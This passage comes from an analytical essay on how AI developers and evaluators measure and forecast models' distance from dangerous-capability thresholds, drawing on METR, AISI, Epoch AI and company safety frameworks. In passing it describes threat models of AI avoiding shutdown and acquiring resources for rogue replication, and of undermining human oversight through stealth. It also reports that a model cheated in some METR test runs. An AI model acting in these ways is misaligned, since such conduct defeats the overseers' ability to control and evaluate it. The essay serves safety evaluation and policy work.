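If the 18 were a random sample of the staff, the 95% upper bound on the share who agreed with that one person would be about 24%. A more basic problem is that this share does not measure the model. The one person may have been wrong, or may have been the only one who had worked out how to use the model well. A developer learns more from the survey by finding out why that person disagreed than by counting the votes.

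By July 2026, Anthropic was comparing its model with more senior people. It gave two reasons why Claude Opus 5 had not crossed its threshold for automated research. The company had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, and the model was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers, "especially relatively senior ones". The change in pace is easier to quantify than substitution, but the result depends on exactly what people are asked to estimate.

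METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, most of them outside the large AI companies. The median estimate was that AI made respondents three times as fast. Median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times across three versions of the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise skip. For example, a researcher might build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needed one. If a threshold were set at a twofold gain, the median estimates would be well above it for speed but at or below it for value. Neither estimate measures the pace of research at a company.

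The answers could also be too high. METR examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain in value. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, possibly because they knew about the organisation's earlier research on this kind of error. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the respondents may not be typical. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value, survey enough people, and question managers or productivity researchers instead of the individuals doing the work.

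### Perceived and measured speed

The research METR's staff knew about was a trial of experienced open-source developers in early 2025. Developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers thought AI had made them roughly a fifth faster, overestimating its effect by about 40 percentage points.

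METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase).

METR considers these later figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. The trial therefore missed many of the cases where AI helped most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

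A developer can't rely on a staff survey to err on the side of caution. Staff who overestimate how much AI speeds them up, as METR found in early 2025, would report a crossing too early. But that 40-point error came from 16 people using early-2025 tools, and employees who know that a "yes" could delay a release have a reason to say "no". A company could check its own survey by timing a random selection of tasks with and without AI, if enough of its staff would still agree to do half of them without it.

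### Combining the two uncertainties

In the example of 12 successes in 40 hacking tasks, the margin was 20 points. The score's standard error was 7.2 points, so the bounded margin was about 8 points by the normal approximation.

The threshold is uncertain too, because experts disagree about the score at which a model becomes dangerous. If the threshold has a standard deviation of 10 points and its error is independent of the error in the score, the standard deviation of the margin is √(7.2² + 10²), or 12.3 points. This is less than the sum of the two standard deviations because the errors sometimes cancel out. Multiplying by 1.645 gives 20.3 points, which puts the bounded margin slightly below zero. The threshold contributes more of the uncertainty than the score does. Even with thousands of tasks and almost no sampling error, the bounded margin would be only 3.6 points.

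If the errors are related, the formula needs another term. With standard deviations σ_T for the threshold and σ_s for the score, and a correlation ρ between their errors, the standard deviation of the margin is

√(σ_T² + σ_s² − 2ρσ_Tσ_s).

The correlation is positive when the same mistake moves the threshold and the score in the same direction. For instance, a developer may set the threshold at human experts' score on the same test. If lenient graders mark both the experts and the model, both scores will be too high, and much of the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If ρ is 0.5, the bounded margin is about 5 points.

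A negative correlation is more dangerous. A team that underestimates how useful AI is may stop elicitation too early, which lowers the score. It may also assume that an attacker needs a very strong model, which raises the threshold. Both mistakes widen the reported margin. The bounded margin is about −5 points at ρ = −0.5 and about −8 at ρ = −1, where the standard deviations add. A developer that doesn't know the correlation can therefore add them to be safe.

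The spread of experts' answers can also understate the uncertainty about the threshold, because it doesn't reflect errors they share. In the laboratory study, the forecasters were wrong in the same direction on average. The errors are also not independent if people choose or reword the threshold after seeing the score. Setting the threshold and its wording before the test removes that problem.

Some uncertainty about a threshold comes from its wording, and treating that uncertainty as random error would hide the need to choose between readings. Claude Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was 0.27 below the level Anthropic considered acceptable and 2.47 below the level it considered a significant risk. Averaging the two margins would give 1.37, which is the distance to a threshold that nobody had proposed. A developer with two such margins should report both and say which one it based its decision on.

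## What past progress says about the next version

Even a carefully tested model's margin from a settled threshold describes a model that the developer will soon replace. To plan safeguards for the next version, the developer has to estimate how long later models will take to reach the threshold, which requires a rate of progress.

### From doublings to days

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at a time horizon of 40 hours. Its present model has a measured horizon of 4 hours, with an upper confidence bound of 8. The number of doublings left is log₂(T/h), where T is the threshold and h the horizon. From the best estimate that is log₂(40/4), or 3.3 doublings, and from the upper bound it is log₂(40/8), or 2.3. Multiplying by the doubling time gives the margin in days:

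| Doubling time | From the best estimate (4 hours) | From the upper bound (8 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 296 days | 207 days |
| 207 days | 688 days | 481 days |

The faster rate is METR's estimate for models released since 2024. The slower one is close to the seven-month doubling time that METR first reported for 2019 to early 2025. If the developer needs 270 days to prepare its safeguards, it will be on time in three of the four cases and two months late in the fourth. The choice of rate matters more here than measurement error, since the slower rate more than doubles every figure.

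### Why an average rate does not bound the next release

Suppose four successive models add 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 2.5 doublings. The average is one doubling per model, but if the developer was 2.3 doublings short of its threshold before the fourth model, that model alone would cross it.

To bound a single release, the developer can calculate a prediction interval, which allows for the scatter of individual models around the trend as well as for doubt about the trend itself. It takes the base-2 logarithm of each earlier model's horizon, so that one unit is one doubling, and fits a straight line against release date. The upper bound for a model released on date x₀ is

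ŷ + t · s · √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²).

Here ŷ is the line's value on that date, s is the standard deviation of the earlier models around the line, n is the number of earlier models, and the xᵢ are their release dates, with average x̄. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution and is larger when there are fewer models. The 1 under the root accounts for the new model's scatter around the line, which more data doesn't remove. The last term grows as the developer forecasts further ahead.

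Suppose the developer has released ten models, 90 days apart, with a scatter of half a doubling around a trend that doubles every 89 days. The latest model is on the trend line at 4 hours, and the next is due in 180 days, when the trend reaches 16 hours. The one-sided 95% upper bound is 27 hours for the trend line alone, but 37 hours for the next model once scatter is included, just short of the threshold. With five earlier models instead of ten, the bound for the next model would be about 64 hours.

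The formula leaves out errors that all the measurements share. If the test's tasks are unrepresentative, every model's horizon is off in the same direction, and the scatter around the line doesn't reveal this error. METR says the errors in its horizons are highly correlated for this reason. Shared errors largely cancel when one model is compared with another, so the growth rate is better known than the level, but comparing a model with a fixed threshold depends on the level.

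In the example, the upper bound of 8 hours is one doubling above the best estimate, and the 37-hour bound is 1.18 doublings above the trend. If the one-doubling gap is entirely shared error and is independent of the scatter, the combined allowance is √(1.18² + 1²), or about 1.55 doublings. That puts the bound for the next model at about 47 hours, which is past the threshold.

A 95% bound also covers only one release. If releases vary independently, the chance that at least one of the next six exceeds its bound is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. No interval of this kind accounts for the possibility that a new training method will make past progress a poor guide.

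### The measured rates

METR recalculated its trend in January 2026, when it enlarged its task suite:

| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, enlarged suite | Time for 2.3 doublings, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 455 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 304 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 207 days |

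Both suites show progress speeding up, but the difference between their growth rates comes largely from the tasks. The new suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper for the same models. METR did not retest the oldest models, so the new suite's figure for the period since 2019 reuses their earlier horizons. In a note that same month, METR estimated that horizons had grown about sixfold over the previous nine months, which works out to a doubling every 106 days. A developer that quotes a doubling time therefore needs to say which period and which tasks it comes from.

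Individual steps are harder to interpret than the trend. METR's January table gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, and its March analysis gave Claude Opus 4.6 one of 11 hours 59 minutes. That looks like 1.2 doublings between two models that METR added to its chart about two months apart, when doubling every 89 days would give 0.7. But METR corrected its fitting program between the two analyses. If the correction lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by the maximum of 20%, the step was 1.5 doublings.

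A few tasks account for much of the increase from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. On four public machine-learning research tasks, Opus 4.5 succeeded 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon is 7 hours 11 minutes. Leaving them out usually changes a model's horizon by only 5–10%, so on private tasks the horizon probably grew by 0.3 to 0.9 doublings, which is roughly on trend. Whether the release counts as a jump or as ordinary progress therefore depends on a handful of tasks.

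Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has been steadier. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen in a roughly straight line by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason step by step. Individual gains were still uneven. OpenAI's o1 scored 6.0 points more than o1-mini, released 96 days earlier, compared with the 3.7 points expected from the trend. Gemini 2.5 Pro set the next record 104 days later, adding 2.0 points, about half the trend. OpenAI's o3 then added 2.4 points in 16 days, four times the trend. The 90% intervals around these scores are about three to five points wide, so some of the unevenness is probably noise.

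The trend for hacking changed quickly. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI reports that it estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. At the first rate, 2.3 doublings take about 19 months, and at the second about 11. A developer relying on these estimates would have lost almost eight months of margin between November and February without any change in its own model.

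Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. To check whether its February estimate depended on any one model, AISI had left out each model in turn, which gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That was reasonable evidence that the past trend was real, but the narrow range did not indicate how the next two models would perform. AISI says its curve is not a prediction, and it could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. It also could not measure the size of the jump well, because its suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all of them every time.

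### METR's forecasts for OpenAI's models

METR has used trends to assess models that a developer has not yet built. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists its assessments of GPT-5 (7 August 2025) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (19 November 2025). Both assessments covered dangers that could arise inside the company before release, so testing the finished model would come too late.

METR named two dangers, automated research and rogue replication. The threshold for automated research was AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without AI, or otherwise causes a rapid intelligence explosion. For rogue replication, it was AI that can avoid shutdown and can acquire and keep the resources it needs to run independently of people.

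For GPT-5, METR concluded that further "incremental development" was very unlikely to reach either threshold. It defined this as an improvement no greater than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, with no meaningful change in the model's design or in the tools and access that affect risk. On the original task suite, o3 reached 94 minutes and GPT-5 reached 138, an increase of 0.55 doublings. Another increase of that size would lead to about 3 hours 23 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 2 hours 42 minutes, so its improvement was within the limit.

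METR acknowledged in the later report that the definition was circular. It limited the forecast to improvements that turned out to be small, but a developer can't know in advance whether its next model will be a small improvement. METR therefore switched to a fixed period of six months.

For the new forecast, METR repeatedly resampled its test results to get many plausible pairs of a horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a growth rate for OpenAI's models. It projected the horizon forward from each pair, starting 60 days early in case OpenAI had already been using an equally capable model internally. It then took the 97.5th percentile of the results for each future date. The worst case was a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought that most other ways of extending the trend would stay below 20 hours, so it used 20 hours as its bound. In the example with the 40-hour threshold,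 starting 60 days early would cut the most pessimistic margin from 207 days to 147.

METR called this extrapolation aggressive, but its growth rate was close to what METR estimated as typical soon afterwards. Going from 2 hours 42 minutes to 13 hours 25 minutes takes 2.3 doublings. The extrapolation allowed about 210 days for this, including the 60-day head start, which implies a doubling time of about 90 days. In January, METR's central estimate of the doubling time for models since 2024 was 89 days on the enlarged suite and 109 days on the original one.

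METR used judgement to get from a 20-hour horizon to a conclusion about the two dangers. It expected the horizon at an 80% success rate to be about a quarter as long, so agents would still often fail at day-long tasks. It also reasoned that checking AI-written code in detail probably takes more than 10% of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas. If all work needed such a check, the speed-up could not reach tenfold. METR had also found that agents do worse in messy real settings than on tests. For example, one agent could solve hour-long programming tasks but still make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

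These reasons are sensible, but they don't put either threshold on the scale of hours. METR said that 20 hours was below the level it considered necessary for catastrophe but didn't say how far below, so nobody can calculate a margin from the report. One piece of its evidence has also weakened. METR cited its early 2025 trial, in which AI tools didn't make experienced developers faster, but its later trial pointed to a modest speed-up.

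The forecast also relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR did not verify. OpenAI said that it had not suppressed the relevant abilities, that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, and that the results fitted the growth in effective compute. METR also assumed that there would be no exceptional breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power, and noted that it had been making such projections for only about eight months.

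Later results weakly support the forecast for OpenAI. An AI-generated news item credited to Smith puts GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 5.7 hours, which is well under the bound but needs confirmation. GPT-5.5, one of the two models that broke AISI's hacking trends, would have been the more important test, but in May 2026 METR listed it among the recent models for which it had no time horizon.

GPT-5.6 Sol followed in June, about a month after the six-month period ended. METR (2026) estimated its horizon at 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours, when runs with cheating counted as failures. The estimate was 71 hours with those runs left out and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. METR judged that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models, partly because of the long-term trend. The trend may be the best evidence available when the test can't measure a model,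 but evaluators can't use it to detect a model that has departed from it.

Other companies' models did not all stay within the same limits. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, was above the April worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes, but the March correction lowered it to 11 hours 59 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. This result doesn't refute METR's forecast, which did not cover Anthropic, but a government that had treated the worst case as an industry-wide limit would have been wrong within six months.

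The comparison is also rough because METR made the forecast with its original suite and measured the later models with the enlarged one. If the enlarged suite had raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon by 55%, as it did GPT-5's, the worst-case forecast for April would have been about 21 hours instead of 13.

### Smooth trends and sudden gains

People who expect predictable progress can point to a long record. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the time horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (which would reach infinity at a fixed date). It found similar exponential growth in other domains, though at different levels, and as of its May 2026 update it had seen no sign of a slowdown. AISI's February estimate of the doubling time for hacking, 4.7 months, was close to the 4.2 months it calculated from METR's software results.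 GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon also fell between the predictions of METR's four-month and seven-month doubling trends.

Progress sped up in 2024, which counts against this view. Epoch AI estimates that its index began growing 90% faster in April 2024 and that METR's horizons began growing 40% faster that October. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that three of four measures of capability sped up, and reasoning models brought a one-off jump as well as a faster trend. Anyone who extended the earlier trend in early 2024 would have been too low on both counts. The trend has changed once in five years, around the time developers changed how they train models, and it could change again.

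Jumps are more common on individual tasks. Opus 4.5 never succeeded at one public exercise in training a chat model, and Opus 4.6 always did. Steady improvement can produce such a jump. If a task has ten steps that must all be done correctly, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the task 60% of the time. An average over hundreds of tasks hides these jumps because they happen at different times.

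Capabilities across a whole field can also get ahead of their trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can write attacks on known flaws. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval from one to five. An earlier version of Mythos Preview had scored close to GPT-5.5, so much of the jump came between two versions of Mythos Preview.

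The evidence on finding new flaws is less clear. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 organisations rose to 262% above its 2025 level in May 2026, after Anthropic had given partners access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked software library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw. Epoch AI therefore considers the model a clear jump in exploiting flaws but is unsure how much it improved on earlier models in finding them.

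Good evidence supports both cases, but they apply to different questions. A general trend is a fair guide to when the average model will reach some level of general ability. Most capability thresholds concern a narrow ability, such as writing working attacks, so a developer should use the record of that ability and allow for a jump. A six-month allowance for a model arriving ahead of the hacking trend would have been too short for Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI's best estimate. Covering the upper end of the interval would have required 13 months.

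### Why tests fall behind

Sudden progress also makes it harder to have the right tests ready. Bova, Di Stefano and Han model this problem mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They place dangers on a single scale from mild to severe. Each test can detect one level of danger, and evaluators use the highest level they detect as their estimate of how dangerous the AI is. The paper assumes that tests can miss dangers but never raise false alarms, so the estimate is never too high and is usually too low.

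If tests detect dangers at a constant rate k per level, the chance of missing a model that is d levels past the threshold is e^(−kd). If k is 0.5, evaluators would miss a model one level past the threshold 61% of the time and a model four levels past it 14% of the time. In one of the paper's illustrations, where danger rises by one level per period, making the tests four times as sensitive cut the average delay in noticing that the threshold has been crossed from 1.5 periods to 0.5.

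The delay gets much worse if good tests run out just above the threshold. Bova and colleagues put the threshold at level 5 and lowered the detection rate to 0.1 above level 6, which raised the chance of never noticing the crossing from just under 10% to about 40%. When they moved the threshold past the point where good tests ended, that chance rose above 80%.

Evaluators have to decide in advance which tests to build, so when progress is uncertain, their tests can fall behind the models. In the paper's simulations of a growing test suite, evaluators who spent a limited budget only on dangers close to the current level fell further behind over time. Suppose they always build tests reaching two levels above the highest danger they have detected, while the real danger rises by three levels each round. After three rounds, their tests can detect a rise of at most six levels, but the real danger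 has risen by nine. The error grows each round because evaluators use the low estimate as the starting point for the next set of tests. If progress speeds up, evaluators who rely on the past trend will also notice the change late.

If evaluators instead build only the most severe tests, they see little of models' progress toward the threshold and may cut their funding because nothing seems to be happening. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting the budget between harder tests and tests close to the current level. They also expect competition to make the problem worse, since companies racing to release models have less time to build tests for them.

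The paper's numbers are illustrative, and it says that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Real dangers do not fall on one scale, real tests raise false alarms, and the paper could not estimate detection rates for existing evaluations. It is best read as an argument about the direction of the effect rather than its size, and METR's experience is consistent with it. When METR increased its number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the best estimate to 2.3 times. Better tests alone added 0.9 doublings to the bounded margin, or about 83 days at an 89-day doubling time.

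The improvement did not last long. METR announced the enlarged suite on 29 January 2026, and on 8 May it added its warning that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. In the example, if the developer takes 180 days to build longer tasks, its best model's reading will rise from 4 hours to about 16 in that time. The developer therefore has to start building tasks longer than 40 hours while its models still fail most tasks that take a single working day.

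## What developers have promised and published

A model can cross a threshold between rounds of tests, and developers' first safety policies tried to account for this. In 2023 Anthropic set numbers for how often it would test and how early the tests would give a warning. It has since dropped both, and Google DeepMind has dropped its own testing interval. Developers now often report that they cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold.

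### Anthropic's 4× interval and 6× buffer

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. ASL-2 covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities, such as Anthropic's Claude 2. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to replicate on their own.

Anthropic promised to test for the next level after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The tests were supposed to give a warning before a model became dangerous. Anthropic aimed for a safety buffer of 6×, so a model would trigger the warning at about a sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the real threshold.

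Suppose the real threshold is 600 units of effective compute, so the warning level is 100. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model at 99 units, gets no warning, and tests again at 396. The second test gives the warning, when the model is still a factor of 1.5 below the threshold. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the testing interval to leave this room for training to continue safely during the tests. If a training run lasts 100 days, uses computing power at a steady rate, and ends exactly at the threshold, the last factor of 1.5 takes about 33 days.

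Anthropic would pause training and investigate if a warning came before it had the next level's security measures ready. It could replace a test that proved too cautious, but it had to update the published policy before training resumed. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights, and its senior staff would consider deleting them.

This scheme works only if the developer knows what score a model gets at a sixth of the threshold's effective compute. Anthropic did set a threshold score for replication, 50% success on a list of tasks. An outsider who learned that a model had scored 20% could calculate a margin of 30 points, but closing it might take a tenfold increase in effective compute or only a twofold one, because scores on tasks with many steps can stay low as compute grows and then climb quickly.

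New techniques could also use up the buffer. When Anthropic tested a model, it counted the best techniques it knew of that cost less than 1% of the original training, but it could not count techniques that nobody had found yet. A new technique with a 5× gain, smaller than most of the gains that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, would reduce a 6× buffer to 1.2×. If only the factor of 1.5 was left, the same technique would take the model past the threshold.

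### Why Anthropic dropped the buffer

Anthropic removed the 6× buffer in version 2.0 of the policy, in October 2024. It kept the factor of four, but used it to decide whether a new model differed enough from the last fully tested one to need full testing again. It also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. In its change log, Anthropic explained that the three-month schedule had forced teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. It still hoped to set a numerical buffer, but thought the science was too immature to "make confident predictions about the precise buffer".

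Anthropic now had to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold, rather than rely on preset tests. The argument had four parts. Staff had to identify the most likely threats and run tests showing that the model lacked the skills those threats required. They also had to show that people with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful results from it, and forecast how much the results might improve before the next full round of tests. The last two parts deal with the elicitation gap and progress over time, which the single factor of six had been meant to cover. But the forecasts were informal, and the policy gave no number for how far below a threshold a model had to be.

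For AI research, version 2.0 did include an early checkpoint that outsiders could partly verify. Anthropic would treat the threshold as ruled out as long as its models could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This left a buffer, because automating all of an entry-level researcher's job is much harder. A reader could compare the checkpoint with METR's time horizons, but wouldn't know which horizon to use because the policy didn't say how often a model had to succeed.

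*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on LessWrong, criticized the new schedule as weaker than the original because Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether a model was due for full testing. Anthropic had also stated that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. A member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team corrected this in a reply to the post, writing that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the models were far enough from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. That is a claim that T − s − g was comfortably positive. It may well have been true, but the reply gave no value for any of the three terms.

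Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, no longer ties testing to growth in effective compute. Anthropic wrote that it could not yet specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months that covers its public models together and argues how much risk they pose. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must discuss how that model changes the analysis.

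By July 2026, Anthropic's threshold for automated research again included a number. Under version 3.4, Anthropic counts the threshold as crossed if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress. In its example, effective compute grows ninefold a year at the baseline rate, so doubling the rate would produce two years' growth in one, or 81-fold. If measured growth were 27-fold, progress would be 1.5 times as fast as the baseline, halfway to the threshold. Readers could calculate this margin if Anthropic published its measured growth. Because it takes months of faster progress to establish a new rate, the measurement comes late, so Anthropic also counts a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed.

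### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) had a similar design. The company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Its early-warning tests would leave an "adequate safety buffer" below each critical capability level, the company's name for a capability threshold, but it did not say how large that buffer was. A 6× buffer like Anthropic's would have been too small, because a model just below the warning level at one test could reach the threshold by the next.

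By version 2.0, in February 2025, Google DeepMind had changed the schedule, saying it would test its most powerful models "regularly". Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, requires a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. Later versions of the same model need another full assessment only if they have improved enough to undermine the earlier case for safety.

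Google DeepMind has kept the warning levels as "alert thresholds", which are meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model triggers an alert, the company investigates how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response. According to *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking. Readers can infer from such an alert that the margin before the critical level is smaller than a distance Google DeepMind chose, but they can't calculate the margin without knowing that distance.

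Google DeepMind may also lower its alert thresholds if progress speeds up, so that they give more warning. If a model triggers an alert but turns out to be far from the critical level, the company may update the threshold. Both changes make sense when the original level was wrong. However, the second changes the buffer after the company has seen the score, and outsiders can't judge whether it was justified unless the company publishes the old level, the new one and its reasons.

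Version 3.1 also added "tracked capability levels", which cover less serious harm. In biology, for example, the tracked level covers attacks that could do significant but not severe damage. A model could therefore reach a tracked level while remaining well below the critical one. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, as part of normal development.

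The two companies' policies changed as follows:

| Policy | When the company tests or reports | Safety buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 (September 2023) | Every 4× in effective compute and every 3 months | 6× |
| Google DeepMind 1.0 (May 2024) | Every 6× in effective compute and every 3 months of fine-tuning | "Adequate", with no number |
| Anthropic 2.0 (October 2024) | At 4× in effective compute or after 6 months of improvements | An argument that the model is far enough away |
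| Google DeepMind 2.0 (February 2025) | "Regularly" | Alert thresholds |
| Anthropic 3.0 (February 2026) | Risk reports every 3 to 6 months | An argument about the level of risk |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 (April 2026) | Before a new frontier model's first external release | Alert thresholds that the company can adjust |

In 2024, Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research gave the example of a model that made algorithms improve three times as fast. By version 3.1, Google DeepMind had replaced this figure with the wording that AI progress had accelerated "substantially" from historical rates. Anthropic did the opposite, replacing "dramatic acceleration" in 2024 with a doubling in 2026.

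### From "below the threshold" to "cannot rule out"

In 2023, Anthropic could report that tests had found its model "strictly below ASL-3". Under version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a model stayed at its level until it passed a warning test. Under version 2.0, if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. It would upgrade the safeguards and, in parallel, check that the model did not also need the next level's safeguards. Anthropic expected a long period in which it could neither show that models were close to a threshold nor rule out the risk.

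Bayes' rule helps explain why this period arrived. Suppose a developer will add safeguards unless the chance that a model has crossed the threshold is below 1%. If experts initially put that chance at 10%, the model's failure on a test brings it below 1% as long as the test had at least a 91% chance of revealing the dangerous ability if the model had it. Once models have improved and the experts' starting estimate is 50%, the test needs a 99% chance. A test that was good enough for an older model may therefore not be good enough for a newer one.

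Anthropic made this kind of decision with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, when it could not rule out that the model gave significant help to makers of known weapons. The model's system card included both scores and levels, so readers could calculate several margins, but the margins were inconsistent. For Claude Opus 5, in July 2026, Anthropic again could not say with full confidence whether the model had crossed that threshold.

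Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is now much less ambiguous about who is using the model and what counts as help. In version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it lets a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so the threshold doesn't rise as the industry's models improve. Readers still can't calculate a margin, because Anthropic doesn't specify what test result would show that a model can replace such a specialist.

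In February 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber capability, the level below Critical, as a precaution. On 7 August it said that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, and 25 days later it concluded that Astra had them. OpenAI defines Critical by what a model can do to well-defended systems, not by a test score, so readers could not have used the definition in August to calculate how far Astra was from the threshold. They also could not tell from "cannot rule out" whether OpenAI thought a crossing was a remote possibility or quite likely.

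In the summary of its safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted by the newsletter thezvi, Google says it cannot rule out that the model, without safeguards, is "approaching" three levels. This is a weaker statement than OpenAI's, since a model can approach a level while still clearly below it. Two of the three are critical levels, for hacking and for biological information. The third is a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, meaning the ability to get around basic oversight and to understand the setting in which the model is running. Google DeepMind defines this third level as the point where "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control", so Google is uncertain whether Argon is approaching a level that is itself defined by uncertainty.

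A reader could not work out a margin from any of these three statements. The rest of the report doesn't seem to make this much easier, although it contains many test results. The blogger thezvi, who went through it in detail, often found scores with no way to tell what they meant. He also objected that Google sometimes compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always came out ahead. His objection is mainly about ordinary safety tests, such as those for sycophancy, but switching the comparison model would be just as unhelpful in a report on dangerous capabilities.

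### The review of twelve frameworks

These three companies publish more than most. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria are adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, the reviewers gave a score, quoted the framework and explained their reasoning.

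Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. On risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds, the median was 17%, and adopting every best practice would raise a company's score to only 39%.

A lack of thresholds doesn't explain the low scores on risk analysis. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which also compares twelve policies, finds that most describe dangerous capability thresholds and compare them with test results. But Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition, whether a number or a clear description. According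 to the review, thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly. A company can't show that its margin is large enough if it hasn't said how much risk it accepts.

The reviewers also found commitments that had weakened over time without a clear explanation. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including pausing development. Such discretion may be practical while the science is uncertain, as the review acknowledges, but it leaves outsiders little to check in advance.

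The percentages are imprecise, so a difference of a few points between two companies means little. The reviewers, working at the organisation SaferAI, based their criteria on a framework that one of them, Campos, had helped to write, so a company with a different but sound approach could lose points. They assessed what companies had written down, which may differ from what the companies do, and checked whether commitments were present without judging their quality. The finding on risk tolerance is more reliable because it applies to all twelve companies, and anyone can check the quotations behind it.

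Vague wording can also protect a company legally. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. The EU's code of practice also requires signatories to supply a framework. It is much easier to prove that a company broke a promise to test at every 4× increase in effective compute than a promise to test "regularly". Such rules could therefore discourage developers from committing to precise numbers unless the rules also require them.

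### Fixed buffers, judgement and precaution

A fixed buffer has the advantage that the developer chooses it before seeing the score. If the developer publishes the threshold, the buffer and the score, anyone can check its decision by subtraction. Anyone can also easily see if the developer later reduces the buffer, which Stelling and colleagues count as an advantage of stating risk tolerances explicitly.

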